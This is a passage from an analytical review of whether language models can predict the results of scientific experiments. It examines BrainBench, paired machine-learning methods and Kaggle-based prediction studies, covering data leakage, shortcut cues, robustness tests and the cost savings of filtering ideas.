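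The same caution applies to the 67.5% that the best Qwen3 model scored on Wen and colleagues' pairs. Those pairs are newer than GPT-4.1's training cut-off, but Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and its training data may include many of the papers. Leakage could therefore account for part of its lead over Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024.

A sound time split would vary only the date, comparing pairs from just before and just after a model's cut-off that come from the same field and have similar gaps between the methods. A drop in accuracy at the cut-off would then be strong evidence of leakage.

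Other tests of scientific forecasting vary in how carefully they use dates. Ai2, a research institute, claims "no risk of contamination" for its dataset because much of the data is newer than the models' cut-offs. The rest may be older, and the stated cut-offs may be wrong. *Proof of Time* gives models an offline copy of evidence from before a cut-off and asks them to forecast later outcomes, such as citation counts and benchmark records. Working offline stops models from searching for newer documents, but it can't remove anything they learned in training.

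Paleka and colleagues regard recording predictions before anyone knows the outcome as the gold standard. The results can take months or years to arrive, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones tested. Machine-learning researchers can shorten the wait by running the experiments themselves.

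## Checking whether the way a question was made gives away the answer

A question's wording may give away the answer to a model that has never seen the result. On BrainBench, the scientists who ran a study wrote one version of the abstract and an editor altered the other, so a model may be able to detect the editing. In the machine-learning questions, researchers often published one of the two methods because it beat its rivals, so a model may only need to recognise which one.

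### Awkward wording in altered abstracts

An editor who changes the result in an abstract has to fit the new result into sentences someone else wrote. If the altered copy reads a little awkwardly, its perplexity will rise, and a model will pick the original even if it can't predict what the experiment would show.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep the edits from giving away the answer. They told GPT-4, for example, that changing "decline" to "enhancement" also means changing "a" to "an". But grammatical text can still be odd. Mistral-7B's perplexity gap reached roughly 0.5 in abstract 37, where the edits exchange words such as "palatability" and "diversity", but stayed below 0.1 in abstract 40, where they mostly exchange "lower" and "higher". Odd word choices could explain the larger gap, but so could a result that is easy to predict.

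To find out where the models' accuracy came from, Luo and colleagues showed them each altered sentence without the rest of the abstract. Awkward wording usually stays awkward out of context, so a model that relied on it should still have done well. Instead, accuracy fell sharply. Luo and colleagues show this result in a bar chart without giving the numbers. They conclude that the models combine information from the whole abstract, including the background and methods.

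That conclusion is a little hasty, because accuracy would have fallen somewhat anyway. Many abstracts have several altered sentences, and this test scored each one separately and averaged the scores. Suppose awkward wording lets a model pick the right version of a single sentence 65% of the time. If five such sentences gave independent clues, a majority vote among them would be right 76% of the time. A model that relied only on awkward wording would therefore do worse on single sentences than on whole abstracts.

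In another, more informative test, Luo and colleagues swapped result sentences between abstracts from the same section of the journal, so that the results no longer matched the background and methods around them. Each abstract kept the same number of results. Accuracy fell significantly, though less than it did on single sentences. An awkward phrase would have moved with its sentence, so the models must have used something in each study's own background and methods. The remaining accuracy could come from general knowledge of neuroscience, awkward wording, or both.

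Another check is to compare the models' accuracy on questions written by GPT-4 and questions written by people. A language model would probably find GPT-4's edits more natural than a person's, so if awkward editing had given away the answers, the models should have done worse on GPT-4's questions. Their accuracy was about the same on both sets, and their lead over the experts shrank mainly because the experts did better on GPT-4's questions. This is fairly good evidence that awkward editing isn't the main explanation for the models' success. However, GPT-4's questions may have had other flaws that helped both people and models.

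A direct test would be to have the same editor rewrite both versions, one with the true result and one with a false result. Both would then contain edited text, so a model could no longer use awkward wording to tell which was the original. Luo and colleagues don't report a test like this.

### Background written after the result

Scientists usually write the opening of an abstract after they know the study's result. If a team finds that a drug impairs memory, they may open with earlier evidence that memory depends on the receptor the drug blocks. If the drug had improved memory, they might have opened with evidence that the same receptor limits learning. Both versions of a BrainBench question keep the published opening, so it may point to the true result, a clue that a researcher still planning an experiment doesn't have.

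The experts read the same openings and scored only 63.4%, so any hints can't be obvious to a neuroscientist. But a model may use hints that people miss. It was trained on a huge number of abstracts whose openings and results were written together, and it could pick up patterns in how authors lead up to a finding. Models and people mostly had difficulty with different questions, which suggests that they rely on different information.

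The swapped-sentence test doesn't settle this either, because separating a result from its background removes both the scientific information and any hints from hindsight. The GPT-2 models trained from scratch also don't settle it, because they could have learned the same writing habits from older papers.

The best remedy is to make questions from descriptions that scientists wrote before they had results. Forecasts of economics experiments are already based on preregistered plans. Some neuroscience journals also accept registered reports, in which authors submit their background and methods before collecting data. If models did much worse on questions made from these reports than on those made from ordinary abstracts in the same field, a likely reason would be that the abstracts, written after the results were known, hint at them.

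### Models trained on reversed text

Some models trained on backwards text do well on BrainBench. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* reversed twenty years of neuroscience papers character by character, so that "memory" became "yromem". It trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on this text, with a tokenizer made for it, and three more on the same papers in the normal order. It also reversed the BrainBench questions for the backward models.

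The backward models scored slightly higher than the forward ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The comparison involves only three pairs of models, so it can't establish that the two directions are exactly equal. In both directions, larger models did better and the largest beat the human experts.

This sounds stranger than it is. Let *B* be the background and methods of an abstract and *R* its result. The probability of the whole text is the same whichever part comes first:

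*p*(*B*) × *p*(*R* given *B*) = *p*(*R*) × *p*(*B* given *R*).

Suppose a model has learned from 100 invented abstracts about a brain region:

| Treatment | Memory impaired | Memory improved |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 40 | 10 |
| Stimulation | 15 | 35 |

A test question describes damage to the region. A forward model assigns "damage" a probability of 0.5 and then "impaired" a probability of 0.8, so the original version has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The altered version, which changes the result, has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A backward model starts with the result. It assigns "impaired" a probability of 0.55 and then "damage" a probability of 40/55, so the original again has a probability of 0.4. The altered version has a probability of 0.45 × 10/45 = 0.1. Both models therefore assign the original four times the probability of the altered version.

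The link between damage and memory loss in this example is real science, so good scores on reversed text are not evidence of a shortcut. They do show that a model can beat the experts just by knowing which backgrounds and results tend to appear together, without working forward from the methods to the result as a scientist would. However, these GPT-2 models are much smaller than the ones that averaged 81.4%, and the experiment does not test whether larger models also use reasoning.

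The backward models had higher perplexity overall, but they were just as good at telling the two versions apart. Their pattern of difficulty was even less like the experts', with an average correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the forward models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* concludes that these models are general pattern learners and warns against treating their success as evidence of human-like thinking.

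The experiment can't show whether the introduction fits the result for scientific reasons or because the authors wrote it to lead up to that result. A backward model reaches the introduction last, and the introduction is identical in both versions, so any difference in its probability depends on how well it fits the result.

### Whether BrainBench is too easy

Wen and colleagues object that BrainBench is easy for a small fine-tuned model. Their objection is even stronger than they make it, since Mistral-7B scored 83% without fine-tuning. But specialists find BrainBench hard, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the questions contain a shortcut that only the model can use or depend on remembering thousands of papers, which models do better than people.

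Models had no such lead over experts in a study by Sehwag and colleagues, which did not ask test-takers to tell an original abstract from an altered one. The models scored between 14% and 26% on its questions, and the experts about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with those on BrainBench because the answer formats differ. The missing lead could mean that part of the models' advantage on BrainBench comes from the altered-abstract format, but the two studies also cover different sciences and use different models.

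The machine-learning pairs avoid the problems of editing a finished abstract, but they don't remove hindsight. Researchers often adjust a method until it works, then describe only the final version, so even a summary without results describes a method that has already been refined through testing, unlike a proposal for an untested one.

### The advantage of a paper's own method

Researchers rarely publish a method that performs worse than the ones they compare it with. Wen and colleagues pair methods that were compared in the same paper and require one of them to be recent, so many of their pairs probably consist of a paper's own method and an older one. A model that could identify the paper's own method might score well by choosing it, without using any information about why it works.

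Its score would depend on how often that method wins, which Wen and colleagues do not report. The closest available figure comes from the leaderboard pairs of Mule and colleagues, where the newer method wins 72% of the time. The rate is probably higher within a single paper, where the authors choose which methods to compare against.

If the newer method won 85% of the pairs, for example, always choosing it would beat the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's 77% by 8 points, even under the both-orders rule. Anyone with the test set and the publication dates could calculate the real percentage, and any report of the 77% should include it.

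A model can use this shortcut only if it can tell which method is newer. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the summaries but acknowledge that a model might infer the order from what it already knows or from clues such as references. Familiarity could be one of the best clues. GPT-4.1's training data run to mid-2024, so it has probably read a lot about the older methods and little or nothing about the newest. It could have learned from the training pairs that the less familiar method tends to win.

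GPT-3.5 would have much more trouble using this clue, because its training data are older, so methods from 2023 are as unfamiliar to it as methods from 2024. Its small gain from fine-tuning is therefore no evidence against a shortcut that depends on knowing recent papers.

### Stress tests on the machine-learning pairs

Wen and colleagues test for the recency shortcut more directly. They divide the test pairs into those where the newer method won, those where the older method won, and those where the two methods appeared within three months of each other. A model that always chose the newer method would get every pair right in the first group and every pair wrong in the second, so comparing the groups reveals the shortcut however often newer methods win. They report that the fine-tuned system's accuracy was not sensitive to recency.

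This is good evidence that the system does more than pick the newer method. The study doesn't give the size of each group, but even if the older method won in only 10% of pairs, that group would contain about 160 pairs and have a margin of error of about 7 points. A strong preference for newer methods would still be obvious. Dividing the pairs by which method the source paper proposed would better test the own-method advantage, since the newer method is not always the paper's own.

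They also designed two other tests by hand:

- **Length.** They compared pairs where the longer summary described the winner with pairs where it described the loser. The system slightly favoured longer summaries, but it could still recognise many long, complicated ideas that didn't work.
- **Famous laboratories.** They added the names of ten well-known laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summary of the losing method. The system proved resilient to the change. The test doesn't show whether the system recognises a famous laboratory's method from its description and favours it for that reason.

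To cover more possibilities, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features. In each of 500 rounds, they gave it five random pairs of ideas, sorted into the ideas the system had preferred and those it hadn't, and asked how the two groups differed. For each proposed feature, a language model then judged whether the winning idea had more of it than the losing one in every pair in the test set. They kept the 289 features for which the answer was yes in 25% to 75% of pairs, and flagged a feature if the system scored below 62% on the pairs where the answer was no.

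| Feature | Accuracy where the winner has more of it | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New conceptual frameworks for learning and transferring knowledge | 81.6% | 61.2% |
| Tailored to specific types of data or tasks | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| More technical detail about the model | 77.9% | 70.6% |
| More advanced probability and mathematics | 79.7% | 73.8% |
| Average of the 34 flagged features | 82.1% | 61.3% |
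| Average of all 289 features | 81.3% | 68.5% |

A system that relied on just one of these features would score close to 0% in the right-hand column when that feature favoured the loser. The actual system averages 68.5% there, and 61.3% on the flagged features. Guessing can't average more than 50% under the both-orders rule. So none of the 289 features explains the system's accuracy alone.

The results look somewhat better than they are, partly because the right-hand column includes pairs where the two ideas have about the same amount of a feature. A shortcut based on that feature doesn't lower accuracy on those pairs, so accuracy on the pairs where the feature favours the loser could be lower than 68.5%.

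The 75% limit is a more serious problem, because the most useful shortcuts are features that nearly all winners share. If a paper's own method usually wins, a feature such as "fixes a weakness in the other method" might hold for 80% of winners, and the procedure would have discarded it untested. Wen and colleagues dropped 211 of the 500 proposals but don't say how many were above the 75% limit.

Some differences in the table may also reflect sound judgment. Wen and colleagues note that the system often favours more complex or more specialised ideas. If such ideas tend to work better, a good predictor should favour them, and it will make more mistakes on the exceptions. Even so, the researchers say they "cannot rule out" that the system relies on spurious features.

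### Many weak clues at once

Testing features one at a time can miss a model that combines many of them. Imagine a test-taker that knows nothing about machine learning but checks 25 unrelated features of the two summaries, each of which points to the winner 57% of the time. It chooses whichever method more of the features favour. A short calculation shows how it would do:

| Test-taker | Overall | Where a given feature favours the winner | Where it favours the loser |
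|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 25 weak features (invented) | 76% | 82% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, average of 289 features | 77% | 81.3% | 68.5% |

The invented test-taker would pass all of these tests, since its accuracy never falls below 62%. Its scores are nearly the same as the real system's. This doesn't mean GPT-4.1 works the same way. Real features overlap, so it would take more than 25 of them to reach the same accuracy. But we can't tell from the scores Wen and colleagues report whether the system understands methods or relies on a large collection of superficial clues.

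GPT-3.5's poor result is more useful here. Adding up clues in the text is fairly simple, and 6,000 examples should have been enough for GPT-3.5 to learn at least some of them. It scored 53.7%, which suggests that clues in the wording alone are not enough to reach 77%. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-3.5's ordinary accuracy could have been higher.

Mule and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models were also robust to paraphrasing and to changes in recency, length and position. Paraphrasing is a useful addition because it changes many words at once while keeping the method the same, so a model that relied on particular words should lose accuracy.

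They also checked wording less directly, by having GPT-5 write the summaries for their 705 pairs from outside language processing so that the style would differ from the training data. The new style may therefore also have contributed to the models' low scores on these pairs. A researcher could measure its effect by having GPT-5 summarise the methods in the original test set again and seeing how much accuracy changes.

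### A check with word counts

A much simpler program can test for combinations of clues. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for similar cues in 19 multiple-choice tests of language models, on subjects such as law, moral judgment and formal logic.

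They counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each question, and trained a logistic regression to predict the correct answer from these counts. They also tried simple measures of readability and variety of vocabulary. This kind of model can't follow an argument or apply a law, so if it predicts the answers to new questions, the wording must give some of them away. Researchers had already found this problem elsewhere. For example, a language model called BERT had learned to use the word "not" as a clue to the right answer on a test of reasoning.

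Because the tests offered between two and seven options, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured success with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

κ = ( accuracy − chance ) / ( 1 − chance ).

A kappa of 0 means accuracy no better than chance, and 1 means perfect accuracy. With two options, an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.2. The word-count program scored above 0.2 on several of the 19 tests and at or below chance on others.

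Predictable answers don't prove that language models use the same clues. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared language models' accuracy on the questions the program had got right with their accuracy on those it had got wrong. On tests where the program did well, many models did better on the questions it had got right, but there were enough exceptions that the researchers call their findings inconclusive. Models did not generally score higher on the tests with predictable answers.

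Neither BrainBench nor the machine-learning pairs were among the 19 tests, and no one appears to have published a word-count check of either. A researcher could easily run one on the machine-learning pairs by subtracting the count of each word in one summary from its count in the other, training the program on the 6,000 older pairs, and testing it on the 1,585 newer ones. If the program scored 70%, most of GPT-4.1's 77% could come from wording. If it scored 50%, simple wording clues would be an unlikely explanation, though the program couldn't detect a shortcut based on which methods a model has read about.

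BrainBench has too few questions to train such a program, but GPT-4 could alter several thousand older abstracts to provide the examples. The program might learn, for instance, that published abstracts contain "increased" more often than "decreased", so the version with the increase would be a better guess whatever the experiment was about.

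## Testing on experiments with unpublished results

Testing models on unpublished results rules out leakage, because those results can't be in the training data. New experiments also include failures, whereas published pairs come mostly from papers that report a success. New results, however, cost more to obtain. Wen and colleagues paid students $5 to check a question against a published paper, but a new result requires someone to build the method and run it alongside competing methods.

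### New methods against their baselines

Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned system on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half proposed by a language-model agent and half written by NLP researchers. Expert researchers carried out the experiments, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was supposed to improve on and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs.

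The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 78%. Someone tossing a coin would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill.

The score is well below the system's 77% on published pairs. But all the new ideas concern language models, so the 45 published NLP pairs are a fairer comparison. The system scored 64.4% on those, almost the same as on the new ideas, so there is no sign that leakage inflated the earlier score. With so few pairs, though, a difference of 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

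A bigger problem is that Wen and colleagues don't report how often the new idea won. If it won between 13 and 20 of the 33 pairs, the system did better than always choosing the new idea or always choosing the baseline. Otherwise, one of those two rules would have done at least as well as the system.

The projects appear to come from a larger experiment, which *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes in full. The experiment covered 43 ideas, 24 from a language model and 19 from people. Reviewers rated the effectiveness of each finished project from 1 to 10, where 3 means mostly on par with existing methods, 5 means mixed results, and 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests. The language model's ideas averaged 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8. The typical new idea therefore brought little reliable improvement, and it probably won less often than newer methods do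 in published pairs. The number of wins can't be calculated from the ratings, because a method with tiny, mixed gains can still win on two benchmarks out of three.

The system had learned from published pairs, where newer methods usually win. If the new ideas in this test lost most of the time, a system that had learned only to prefer the new method would have scored below 50%, so that preference alone could not explain the system's 63.6%.

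Wen and colleagues' test retains one source of hindsight, because they took the description of each idea from a paper written after the researchers knew the result. The original proposals exist, so a cleaner test would use them. The difference may be small, since Si and colleagues allowed only changes to experimental details, such as the dataset or number of examples, and found about three changes per project.

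Wen and colleagues give no score for human experts or off-the-shelf models on the 33 pairs, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped.

### What reviewers expected

Si and colleagues provide something close to a human baseline, because NLP researchers rated how effective each idea would be before anyone tried it. Reviewers from a similar population later rated the finished projects.

| Source of the ideas | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiment | Correlation across ideas |
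|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (24 ideas) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| People (19 ideas) | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |

The reviewers wrongly expected the language model's ideas to work better. Within each group, their expectations had almost no relation to the later ratings. The correlations have a margin of error of about ±0.4, and the later ratings are also noisy, so the reviewers may have had some skill that this comparison did not detect. Still, the result is consistent with the 48.9% that NLP experts scored on published pairs.

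One problem is that many reviewers judged the ideas on the assumption that they would work. One reviewer wrote of an idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and added that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded.

The study's design limits selection bias fairly well. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, but only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. Dropouts therefore probably did not remove many of the worst ideas.

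Researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per project and $114,000 for all 43 projects, before computing and review costs. If the fine-tuned system's true accuracy is 63.6%, a test would need a little over 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing. At the same rates, those pairs would cost about $280,000.

A set like this is also useful only for a short time. Si and colleagues released their data in 2025, and several of the researchers turned their projects into papers. Newer models may have been trained on the results, so testing them on results they haven't seen would require new experiments.

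### Many short experiments

Bansal and colleagues used fewer resources by running small experiments that a computer can finish in minutes. They took eight tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the machine-learning contest website Kaggle. The tasks include recognising dog breeds, predicting New York taxi fares and identifying who wrote a passage of horror fiction.

For each task, Bansal and colleagues started from a working program with a middling score. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This gave 12 ideas per model per task, or 288 in total. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas. Each run had a 15-minute limit, so all 288 took at most 72 hours, less than the average researcher spent on a single prompting idea. Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 ideas because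 a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, leaving 269.

Five models then predicted the new score without training on the task. They read the competition's description, the full program, its current score, the idea and the exact change to the code.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
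| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Every slope is below 1, so all five models underestimated large changes. Kimi K3 underestimated them the most. When the score rose by 2 standard deviations, it predicted a rise of only about 0.5 on average. The reverse slope, in the last column, is also below 1 for every model, so a laboratory should expect a somewhat smaller change than any of them forecasts.

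Accuracy varied widely from task to task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on the task of recognising toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. Its predictions were least accurate on the two image tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so the true value behind an R² such as 0.39 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, but differences as large as these are unlikely to be due to chance. A good average is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will predict results on a new task.

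More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² hardly changed for the other two models.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether an idea's result depends on how it is implemented. They had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Most of the large differences came from vague ideas or from runs that failed under one of the two models. The researchers found no sign that models made more optimistic predictions about their own ideas.

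### An idea that fooled the best model

One idea concerns a program that identifies dog breeds from photographs. A pretrained network turns each photo into 2,048 numbers, and a simple classifier learns to recognise the breeds from them. The program then copies the classifier's weights into the last layer of a neural network and trains the network further.

Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a plausible idea that would make a classifier's score worse. Astra proposed making the classifier's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, ten times stronger. It gave the justification that this would suit a task with many overlapping features and few photos per breed, but it presumably predicted that the change would fail.

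Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29 standard deviations, and Kimi K3 predicted a drop of 0.17. The score improved by 1.00. Both models got the direction wrong on this idea, but Kimi K3, the weakest model, missed by 1.17 standard deviations because it predicted little change, while Opus 5.5, the best model, missed by 2.29.

The table below adds three other ideas. Opus 5.5 got the direction right on all three, and Kimi K3 on only one:

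| Task | Idea | Actual change | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for free pizza | Add a column showing whether the giver's username is known | +2.75 | +2.96 | −0.54 |
| Taxi fares | Add distances to three airports | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.36 |
| Leaf species | Soften the correct labels during training | −1.16 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| Dog breeds | Strengthen regularisation tenfold | +1.00 | −1.29 | −0.17 |

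The pizza task is to predict whether someone who requested a free pizza online received one. If a giver is named in the data, the person probably received a pizza, so the new column almost reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted the large gain almost exactly, which required careful reading of the data more than knowledge of which machine-learning methods work. The effect of the dog-breed idea is harder to predict from general principles because it depends on how much the original classifier was overfitting.

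### How much the design helped the models

Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse so that the outcomes would be spread in both directions. They told the proposing models not to hint at the expected result. Even so, knowing which instruction lay behind an idea would be very useful:

| Model proposing the idea | Score improved when asked to improve it | Score improved when asked to worsen it |
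|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 27% |

Predicting from the instruction alone, by always assuming that the proposing model succeeded, would get the direction right about 74% of the time. That is higher than the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and only 8 points below Opus 5.5's 82%. The instruction does carry some information about the idea, since it reflects the proposing model's own judgment. But the 74% means that much of Opus 5.5's score could come from telling sincere proposals from deliberately poor ones.

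A research agent normally proposes only changes meant to improve the score. In the half of the data made up of such proposals, about 67% did improve it, so a model would have to be right more than 67% of the time to beat always answering "better". Bansal and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two halves, but anyone could calculate it from the data they released. R² would probably also be lower on these proposals alone, because their outcomes vary less.

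Seeing the code change seems to have mattered less. R² fell for the three strongest models when they didn't see it, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The models still saw the complete original program and its score, which a researcher comparing two early proposals may not have.

The experiments were also small, and none involved training a language model. Each ran only once, so some of the prediction errors may reflect random variation in the results. The outcomes were new, but people have discussed these competitions online for years, and the models' training data probably includes descriptions of similar changes to similar programs. Using this material is legitimate, but less of it would exist for a new research problem.

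Nobody asked human engineers to predict the same outcomes, so the study shows that the 2026 models have some skill, but not whether they have more than an experienced Kaggle competitor. Collecting human predictions would take fairly little work, since the experiments are already done.

### Choosing between two finished programs

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used the same collection of competitions but asked models to choose between two complete programs. They selected 895 varied programs from 1,329 working ones that AI agents had written for 26 tasks. They then paired programs for the same task and removed ambiguous pairs, leaving 18,438.

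| Basis for choosing | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Pick the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Run both programs and compare their validation scores | 72.2% |

The last row shows that even running both programs doesn't always identify the better one. A program's validation score is measured on a part of the training data that it sets aside, and the program with the better validation score may do worse on the competition's hidden test data. DeepSeek's predictions improved on a coin toss by slightly more than half as much as running both programs did, and they took seconds instead of hours.

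The models also received a report on the data. GPT-5.1 wrote a script to summarise the dataset, a human expert checked that the script's output was valid, and GPT-5.1 then explained the results. One report stated that plain accuracy would be misleading because only 8.5% of the examples were positive.

DeepSeek scored 56.7% from the code alone and 61.3% with the report. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the report with irrelevant context, the score was 56.8%, which suggests that the model used facts about the data and did not just benefit from a longer prompt. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek scored 61.3% when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered directly.

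The results are less precise than the number of pairs suggests. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so one unusually good program can affect many answers. Eleven of the 26 tasks supply 73% of the pairs. Zheng and colleagues give a margin of 0.2 points for DeepSeek's score, but this covers only variation between repeated runs of the model, not the choice of tasks. Still, DeepSeek scored above 50% in all three broad areas, with 66.9% on language tasks, 59.3% on images and 57.4% on other data.

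Picking the best of several programs was much harder. DeepSeek identified the best of three 43.4% of the time and the best of five 31.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% and 20% for guessing. Its rankings correlated only weakly with the true order, at about 0.23.

The evidence comparing the model with people is very limited. Zheng and colleagues describe one task on which people preferred a complex neural network and the model correctly chose a simpler method. A single selected example can't show whether the model or people are better in general.

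### Whether off-the-shelf models are still near chance

The 2025 conclusion that models without special training do no better than guessing is too broad. Off-the-shelf models clearly beat chance at choosing between programs, and the strongest 2026 models can also estimate the size of a change with moderate accuracy. But nobody appears to have tested those newer models on the published research methods behind the original finding, and the tasks differ in several ways:

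| | Wen and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two research methods | Two programs for one task | One program before and after a change |
| What the model reads | Summaries of the methods and of related papers | Both programs and a report on the data | The program, its score, the idea and the code change |
| Outcome | Winner on most of at least three benchmarks | Better score on one test | New score on one test |
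| Effect of order | Inconsistent answers count as wrong | Winner's position balanced across pairs | No order to reverse |
| Off-the-shelf result | Near 50% | 58.8% to 61.5% | 69% to 82% for direction |

The scoring rule alone could explain the gap between the first two columns. If DeepSeek changed its choice on 20% of pairs when the order of the programs was reversed, its score would fall from 61.5% to 51.5% under the both-orders rule. That is almost exactly what GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning, so the two studies may have measured similar ability but scored it differently.

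Another likely reason is that the model has read little about new research methods, while Kaggle programs mostly combine well-known techniques. The results from Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 scored 62.0% on programs using traditional methods and 57.7% on those using modern ones, and DeepSeek showed a similar difference. However, the traditional programs may simply have been easier to tell apart.

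The higher scores in the last column are partly due to the deliberately poor ideas, which have no equivalent among published methods. Better models probably account for some of the rest. R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.49 across five models predicting the same 269 outcomes, so the choice of model matters a great deal. A near-chance score for a model from early 2025 is weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would score on the same pairs.

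## Using predictions to choose which experiments to run

A laboratory with more ideas than it can test could test only the ones a model predicts will work. How much this saves depends on the model's accuracy and on how many of the ideas would work.

Suppose 10% of ideas work, and a filter correctly classifies 77% of both the working and the failing ideas. Of 1,000 ideas, 100 work, and the filter passes 77 of them. It also passes 23% of the 900 failing ideas, or 207. The laboratory then runs 284 ideas, of which 27% succeed, so one success takes about 3.7 runs instead of the 10 needed without the filter. Si and colleagues paid their researchers roughly $2,700 per project, and at that rate the cost of a success falls from $27,000 to about $10,000. However, the filter also rejects 23 of the 100 working ideas, so the laboratory never tests them.

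The filter also requires more ideas, 13 per success instead of 10, because it discards some good ones. This matters little when a language model can generate ideas cheaply. Ignoring the cost of the predictions, the filter saves money unless coming up with an idea costs more than about twice as much as testing it.

The same filter helps less when success is common. If half of all ideas work, the number of runs per success falls only from 2 to 1.3. If 1% work, it falls from 100 to about 31.

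### Why pairwise accuracy is a different quantity

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 77% of the pairs built by Wen and colleagues, but that score doesn't measure how well it would filter ideas. Filtering requires judging each idea on its own against some standard, such as a worthwhile improvement on the existing method. A model could rank ten failing ideas perfectly and still not predict that none of them is worth running.

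Pairwise accuracy would overstate the filter's accuracy even if every pair contained one working idea and one failing idea. Imagine that a model gives each idea a score, and that the scores of working and failing ideas form two bell curves of equal width. If a working idea outscores a failing one 77% of the time, the centres of the curves are about 1.04 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them is right about only 70% of the ideas in each group. The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 ideas of which 100 work:

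| Basis for choosing | Working ideas run | Failing ideas run | Runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 900 | 10 |
| Filter that is right 77% of the time | 77 | 207 | 3.7 |
| 77% pairwise accuracy, cut-off halfway | 70 | 270 | 4.9 |
| 77% pairwise accuracy, stricter cut-off | 41 | 90 | 3.2 |

With a stricter cut-off, each success takes fewer runs, but the laboratory misses more than half of the good ideas. That may be sensible if ideas are plentiful and each run takes weeks, but it would be a poor choice if the laboratory had only a dozen ideas.

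### Picking the best of several ideas

A laboratory often wants to find the best idea in a batch, and ranking the ideas is enough for that. Bansal and colleagues give the rule that the top-ranked idea achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain. The rule can be derived in a few steps.

Let *G* be an idea's actual gain and *P* its predicted gain, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. If *G* and *P* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, then ideas with predicted gain *P* have an average actual gain of *r* × *P*.

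Now take *n* ideas, and let *m* be the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. The highest prediction averages *m*, so the idea with that prediction has an average actual gain of *r* × *m*. The idea that is really the best has an average gain of *m*. The ratio of the two is

(*r* × *m*) / *m* = *r* = √R².

The number of ideas cancels out of the ratio, though a larger batch still gives a larger gain.

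For ten ideas, *m* is about 1.54. On average, Opus 5.5, with an R² of 0.49, would pick an idea 0.70 × 1.54, or about 1.08, standard deviations better than a random pick. Kimi K3, which captures 36% of the best idea's gain, would pick one about 0.55 standard deviations better.

Testing several of the top-ranked ideas recovers much of the remaining gain. By a rough calculation under the same assumptions, testing Opus 5.5's top three of ten ideas and keeping the best would capture about 90% of the available gain, compared with 55% for testing three at random.

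Pairwise accuracy does translate into this kind of value. If the pairs are random draws from the batch, the joint bell curve gives

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

An accuracy of 77% corresponds to *r* = 0.75, so the top-ranked idea would give about three-quarters of the best idea's gain. With DeepSeek's 61.5% accuracy on pairs of programs, it would give about 35%. These conversions are rough because neither study drew its pairs at random from the ideas one laboratory would be considering.

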